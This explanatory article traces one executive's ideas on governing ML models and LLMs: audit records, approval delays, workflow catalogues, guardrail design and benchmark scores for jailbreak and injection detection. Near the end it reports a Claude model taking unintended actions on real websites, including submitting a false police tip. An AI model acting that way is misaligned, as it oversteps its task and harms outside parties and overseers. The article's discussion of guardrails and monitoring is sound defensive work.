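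The records also need to include what the model received and returned. Suppose they show the income, debts and job history in the table above and a score of 0.31, meaning an estimated 31% chance that the applicant will not repay. The bank can run version 40 again on the same inputs and should get 0.31. If it gets another score, either the record is wrong or the model also used outside data, such as a credit file, that has changed since March. Algorithmia Insights had a limit of 25 numbers, so if the model had 60 inputs, the bank would have needed to store the full application elsewhere.

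The manifest identifies the code behind version 40, and the hash can confirm that nobody has altered the model file. The manifest may not identify the training data, though. If the code fetched "the last two years of loans" from a database, running it in June would fetch different loans, so the bank needs a saved copy of the data from March. The approver's name should be in the bank's code reviews or its records of approved changes. The model only produced a score, and the loan system refused the application because the bank's limit that day was 0.30, so the bank also has to keep a history of that limit.

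With all these records, the bank can tell which model it used, on what information and with whose approval. It can't tell which facts counted most against the applicant, whether the decision was fair, or whether the applicant's income was really $42,000 or someone mistyped it. It also can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid, because it never made the loan.

The bank could also run the application through version 52. If the score was 0.27, the applicant would now qualify, and the bank would have to decide whether a newer model's score is a reason to reopen an old decision, which it cannot determine from the records.

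### Should companies manage AI like software?

Oppenheimer borrowed many of his controls from software engineering, and his expectations for machine learning help explain why. In July 2021 he predicted that within five years people would talk only about software, not machine learning, because every program would have some machine learning in it. That has not happened, and US bank regulators still issued separate guidance on models in 2026.

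Bunaes called it a mistake to manage AI like ordinary software, partly because of drift and slow approvals. In the case he described, a model needed refreshing every week, but each change took three weeks to approve. He also thought it made no sense to apply the full discipline of software development to data scientists' experiments, since many fail and may be thrown away the next week.

How serious this is depends on whether the reviewers can work on several versions at once. If they can, three versions are always under review, and the bank gets a new model every week, though each is three weeks old when it goes live. If they review one version at a time, the backlog grows by two every three weeks. After a year they have approved 17 of 52 versions, and the last one they approved was already 35 weeks old. The data scientists could avoid the backlog by submitting only every third version,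 but then the bank would get a new model only every three weeks, and the model in use would be between three and six weeks old.

Oppenheimer still wanted to borrow software practices such as automation and tools that track versions of code. He would then ask where the normal software process breaks down because machine learning differs in three ways. The first is that a model's answers are probabilistic. A tester can check a payroll program for the exact right figure, but has to check whether a loan model is right often enough over thousands of past loans.

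The second difference is speed. He called data science "the fastest moving software that's ever existed", which is doubtful, since large web companies were already updating ordinary code many times a day. Perhaps a more important difference is that a reviewer can read the lines of code a programmer has changed but cannot learn much from the thousands of numbers that change when a model is retrained. The last difference is drift, where, as he put it, "things will break without anything changing".

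Bunaes agreed, and suggested trying any new process on a few real models to see where it failed. The two men disagreed less than the word "mistake" suggests. Bunaes also described banks where data scientists saw IT staff as slow and expensive, and IT staff saw data scientists as reckless. Oppenheimer defended the IT staff, pointing out that they are responsible when a fraud detection system goes down. Slow approvals may persist for a similar reason, since a reviewer who lets through a bad update gets blamed, but nobody in particular does when a model is six weeks out of date.

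The bank could follow both men's advice by approving the retraining method once, along with the tests that each new version has to pass. The weekly versions could go live automatically, and a person would step in only when one failed a test or the method changed. That would clear the backlog but change the audit trail. In the disputed loan case, the bank could name the person who approved the method and the tests, and show that version 40 had passed, but it could no longer name anyone who had approved version 40 itself.

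## How did he change the argument for large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can generate text for many tasks. In 2023, as companies began building products on LLMs, Oppenheimer argued that they should worry less about how a model was made and more about what they use it for. He first set this out in a short MLOps Community talk, *Evolving AI Governance for an LLM World* (2023), posted in July. On 9 October he published a fuller version, *Navigating the Shift* (2023), on Guardrails AI's website. He wrote the post for executives and ended it by inviting them to contact him at the company, so it is partly marketing.

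### Seven components

In the post Oppenheimer divided governance into seven components and compared older models with LLMs on each:

| Component | Older models | Difficulty with LLMs | His proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Full records of data sources and design | Too vast and opaque to document this way | Document uses, inputs, outputs and risks |
| Risk management | Similar risks, handled with standard methods | New risks, such as spreading misinformation | Frameworks that adapt to the new risks |
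| Integration | Fitted existing systems fairly smoothly | Complex, and needs a lot of computing power | Custom-built solutions |
| Operations | Basic tools tracked performance | Needs specialised monitoring in real time | Advanced tools, including guardrails |
| Accuracy monitoring | Declines were easy to spot and fix | Subtle declines, such as slowly growing bias | Instruments that detect small shifts in output |
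| Change management | Rare, well-documented updates | Frequent updates that can alter answers a lot | Agile methods, which handle change in small steps |
| Auditing | Transparent enough to trace errors | Complex and opaque | Methods that can trace each output |

Some of these proposals only restate the problem. A company that finds LLMs hard to integrate, for example, learns little from the advice to develop a custom solution.

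The important change, in the first row, is that Oppenheimer wanted companies to catalogue workflows for LLMs, which he explained better in July. Older governance had been "very model centric", he said, because companies recorded where the data came from, which algorithm they chose and how they trained the model. A workflow is the whole sequence of steps that gets a job done. Its catalogue entry would list the providers' models it calls, their versions, the known risks and the guardrails around each call, which are software checks on what goes into or comes out of a model while it runs.

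His reason was that a company cannot rate a model as high-risk or low-risk if it uses the same one for many jobs. Suppose a bank uses one LLM to draft marketing emails, answer questions about fees and summarise loan applications. It makes 1,000 calls a day for each job, and 2% of the answers contain a serious mistake. If a mistake costs $5 in an email, $40 in an answer about fees and $2,000 in a loan summary, the bank loses $100, $800 and $40,000 a day on the three jobs. The model and its error rate are the same for each job, so the bank would learn very little from a rating for the model.

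He also asked companies to write down how each workflow could fail. He argued that nobody can predict exactly what an LLM will write, but a company can work out the outer limits of what might go wrong and decide whether to accept that risk. If the workflow could not meet its quality standard, the job would go to a human expert through a documented process.

This works best when the company limits what the model can do. If a bank's chatbot can issue refunds of up to $50, no single refund can cost more than $50, whatever the model writes. Limiting what a chatbot might say is much harder. Shreya Rajpal (2024), in *Building the Next Generation of Reliable AI*, gave the example of a Chevrolet dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a man an $80,000 truck for a dollar, which the dealership had presumably not anticipated.

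In October Oppenheimer added that companies need policies on which uses to allow. For example, a media company might let staff draft articles with an LLM but ban automatically generated political opinion pieces. Three years later, New York University academics Dhar and Sedoc (2026) took a similar position in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They argue that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, so governments and companies should set rules for its use. They use "guardrails" to mean laws and company self-monitoring, while Oppenheimer usually means software.

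### Were older models really so easy to govern?

According to the October post, older models integrated "relatively seamlessly" with existing systems, were "straightforward" to monitor and had "infrequent and well-documented" updates. Oppenheimer had described these models very differently when he was selling software to manage them.

Between 2018 and 2022 he had complained that governance tools were a patchwork, that models were hard to diagnose and hard to fit into existing systems, and that data science moved faster than any other kind of software.

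Older models were not always transparent either. One of his examples in the post is a system that classifies skin lesions from images. Such systems are usually neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and a doctor cannot read them to learn why the system flagged a mole.

His other remarks from the period are closer to his earlier account. In the July talk, Oppenheimer described the older practices as what companies in regulated industries had to have or "should have had". He dropped that qualification in October, which explains much of the inconsistency. He was comparing older models under ideal governance with LLMs as companies actually found them.

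He again played down the difference between LLMs and earlier machine learning in DataStax's *From Microsoft to MLOps*, an interview that seems to date from late 2023, since the host asked what excited him about 2024. He said access to machine learning was "fairly complex" before LLMs, but he thought running LLMs was "still ML ops", with some different components but much the same workflow and many of the same tools. O'Reilly's undated *AI Superstream* event page lists the problems he covered in a talk on LLM products as stability, accuracy, limited understanding of how live systems perform, and developers' lack of control, most of which he could also have raised while at Algorithmia.

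Part of the contrast holds up. An LLM can do many jobs, including some the company never intended, so a list of models is no longer a good guide to the risks. Its answers are free text, in which mistakes are harder to define and count than missed cases of fraud. Companies also often rent LLMs from a provider that controls the training and updates. They could already rent models through Algorithmia's original marketplace, but those models were much narrower.

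In 2021, Oppenheimer had already advised focusing on use, ten years after US regulators asked banks to record each model's purpose.

### Lineage when the model is rented

A bank that trains its own loan model and keeps good records can trace any version back to its data and code. If it uses a provider's LLM, it can trace the model only as far as the provider. Oppenheimer said in July 2023 that it was very hard to establish where the training data for these models came from, though he added that a company might not need to know.

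The bank also loses several checks it could run on its own model. Without the model file, it cannot calculate a hash to confirm that nobody has altered the model, so it has to trust that a version name refers to the same model this month as last month. Once the provider withdraws a version, the bank can neither roll back to it nor rerun a disputed answer on it. Even while the version is available, a rerun may produce different wording, because an LLM's output is usually partly random.

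But the bank can record everything on its own side of the connection. Suppose its chatbot tells a customer that it has refunded a $35 overdraft fee, and the customer later complains that no money arrived. Besides the caller, time and purpose, which Oppenheimer's five-part question already covers, the bank would want these entries:

| What to record | Example | What it helps the bank find out |
|---|---|---|
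| Model version | The provider's name for the exact version | Whether the problem began with an update |
| Prompt | The bank's instructions and the customer's message | Whether the instructions were at fault |
| Retrieved documents | The fee policy, January edition | Whether the policy was out of date |
| Output | A message confirming the refund | What the bank told the customer |
| Action taken | No refund issued | Whether the chatbot did what it said |

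Retrieved documents are texts that a program looks up and adds to the prompt for the LLM to base its answer on. Rajpal warned that the LLM may not follow them, so the record shows only which documents it was given. With all five entries, the bank has a lineage for the answer, even though it has none for the model.

Oppenheimer wanted companies to test how a change of provider, version or training data affects each workflow. The bank could keep a fixed set of 200 customer questions and run them whenever the provider announces a new version, and every week in case of unannounced changes. If the old version answered 190 acceptably and the new one answers 176, the error rate has risen from 5% to 12%. Someone at the bank has to decide which answers are acceptable, and that takes more work than comparing fraud alerts with known frauds.

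### How Guardrails AI's software works

Rajpal created the software as an open-source library, so anyone can read and reuse its code. She introduced herself as its creator in April 2023 during *Data Privacy and Security*, a panel discussion of LLMs that Oppenheimer moderated (Oppenheimer, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2023). Oppenheimer told DataStax that Rajpal had come up with the problem, and that they spent weeks discussing possible solutions before the library came out.

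*The LLM Guardrails Index* (Rajpal, 2025) describes a design in which an input guard checks the prompt before it reaches the LLM, and an output guard checks the answer before anyone uses it. Each guard combines several guardrails, each of which checks for one problem, such as personal data in a prompt or an invented fact in an answer.

The simplest guardrails use fixed rules, such as a pattern that matches phone numbers. Most guardrails use a small machine learning model trained for one task, such as recognising toxic language. For the hardest checks, such as whether a chatbot's replies are coherent, a guardrail may call a second LLM. Many guardrails combine these methods, trying a faster one first and using a slower one only if the result is uncertain.

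Suppose a customer sends the bank's chatbot a card number and asks about a fee. The input guard masks the number and passes the rest to the LLM. The LLM answers that students never pay this fee, but the output guard finds nothing in the fee policy to support that. The developer decides in advance whether the software then stops with an error, corrects or removes the faulty text, has the LLM try again, or lets the answer through and logs the failure. Oppenheimer wanted companies to log every check, whether it passed or failed, and every correction for auditors.

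A company can also put the guards at a central gateway that every team uses to reach the LLM. Rajpal thought a few checks, such as those for personal data, could apply across a whole organisation, but that others have to suit the application. For example, invented facts are a liability in customer service but may be welcome in fiction.

In 2024 Rajpal criticised asking an LLM to evaluate its own answers, and wondered "who will guard the guards". Using a second LLM as a guardrail reduces that problem without removing it. Her main advice in 2025 was that companies should measure how well guardrails work, since they are themselves machine learning models. It follows that companies should also track guardrail versions and watch for drift.

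### The Guardrails Index

The company tried to supply those measurements. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced a comparison of more than 20 guardrails in six categories: jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules), personal data, harmful content, invented facts, mentions of competitors and restricted topics. The company used public data for some tests and wrote its own for others. It rebalanced the jailbreak data because public collections contained too many attacks based on role play.

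It scored the tools mainly by F1, which combines precision, the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real problems that it catches. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is close to 1 only when both are close to 1.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranked the company's own tools first in all six categories, with scores from 0.65 for personal data to 0.93 for restricted topics. Two of these wins are practically ties. For detecting jailbreaks, Guardrails AI reported 0.8118 for its tool and 0.8101 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small LLM from Anthropic, though its own tool was about 35 times faster. For detecting invented facts, its tool scored 0.7662 against 0.7516 for Bespoke Labs' Minicheck, but took six times as long.

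The jailbreak scores also make the tools look better than they are. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard scored 0.67 even though, according to Rajpal, it labelled every prompt an attack, which makes it useless as a filter. A tool that flags everything has a recall of 1, and it scores 0.67 only if its precision is about 0.5, so about half of the test prompts must have been attacks. Attacks are much rarer in most live services.

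Guardrails AI described its tool as about equally good at catching attacks and allowing legitimate prompts, which would put both rates near 81%. If a bank received 10,000 prompts a day and 50 were attacks, the tool would catch about 40 of them and block about 1,900 legitimate prompts. The bank could make the tool less sensitive, but the tool would then miss more attacks.

Other results show important weaknesses. The company's tool for personal data scored 0.65 overall, against 0.37 for Microsoft's widely used Presidio, but only 0.44 on people's names, where the best tool scored 0.45. Guardrails AI reported that its competitor check caught 82% of mentions of competitors with an F1 of 0.67, which implies that about 44% of its alerts were false.

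The company chose the tests and won all of them, although it published its data so that others could repeat them. Tests by others also give reason for caution. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark of 19 guardrail models in eight fields including finance and law, found that many models did much better on some kinds of risk than on others. Mozilla.ai tested guardrails on AI agents in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* Some showed promise at detecting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but Mozilla.ai found "critical gaps" in protecting function calls, the requests through which an agent acts.

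### Are guardrails enough?

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski criticize companies for treating guardrails as their main protection. They describe guardrails as cheap, fast filters that catch obvious problems but miss legal risks that depend on context. For example, a chatbot can give plausible but wrong medical advice without using a banned word. They want lawyers to ask what the guardrails do not cover and what happens when they fail, and they want companies to test how a system responds to ordinary users, not only to attackers. All three work for Luminos.AI, which also sells AI governance software, so they too benefit if readers decide that guardrails are not enough.

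Their description fits keyword filters better than the more elaborate tools Rajpal described, though they consider those limited too. Their warning about discrimination is stronger, because a guardrail usually examines one exchange at a time. If a lender's chatbot discourages 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another, every reply may be polite and accurate, and the difference appears only when someone compares thousands of them.

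This is a good argument against relying on guardrails alone, which Oppenheimer did not recommend. In his October list, he put guardrails under operations, one of seven components, and also asked for policies on use, better testing for bias and the most scrutiny for high-risk uses. He was less careful in his sales pitch, telling DataStax that the software offers "some level of guarantees" about how a model will behave. That is fair for simple checks, such as whether an answer is in the right format or a refund is under $50, but the Index scores do not support a guarantee about jailbreaks, personal data or invented facts.

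### Keeping records and reading them

Oppenheimer's proposals for auditing LLMs are mostly about what to log. A case from 2026 shows why a company also has to plan who will read the log. On 9 October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

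Anthropic eventually identified which model had sent the tip, so it presumably had some record. That record didn't help the police until someone found the right entry and understood it.

Such an entry is hard to find among so many others. If a bank's LLM handles 10,000 calls a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, reading them all takes 333 hours. A random sample of 100 takes just over three hours to read, but has only a 1% chance of including any particular call. Guardrail alerts help only with problems that a guardrail detects, and a false tip that passed every check would go into the log as a success. The bank would do better to list every call in which the LLM did something outside the bank, such as submitting a form, and have a person check those first. It can do this only if it records actions as well as text.

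Oppenheimer may now be working on this problem. His MLOps Community profile lists him as head of product at Hyperparam, a company founded by Kenny Daniel, his co-founder at Algorithmia. Hyperparam makes a tool for searching, scoring and labelling very large data files, and Daniel wrote on Product Hunt that AI teams are often overwhelmed by their chat logs. Oppenheimer's last substantial public comments on governing LLMs appear to be from the DataStax interview, so it is unclear how he would apply his seven components to agents.
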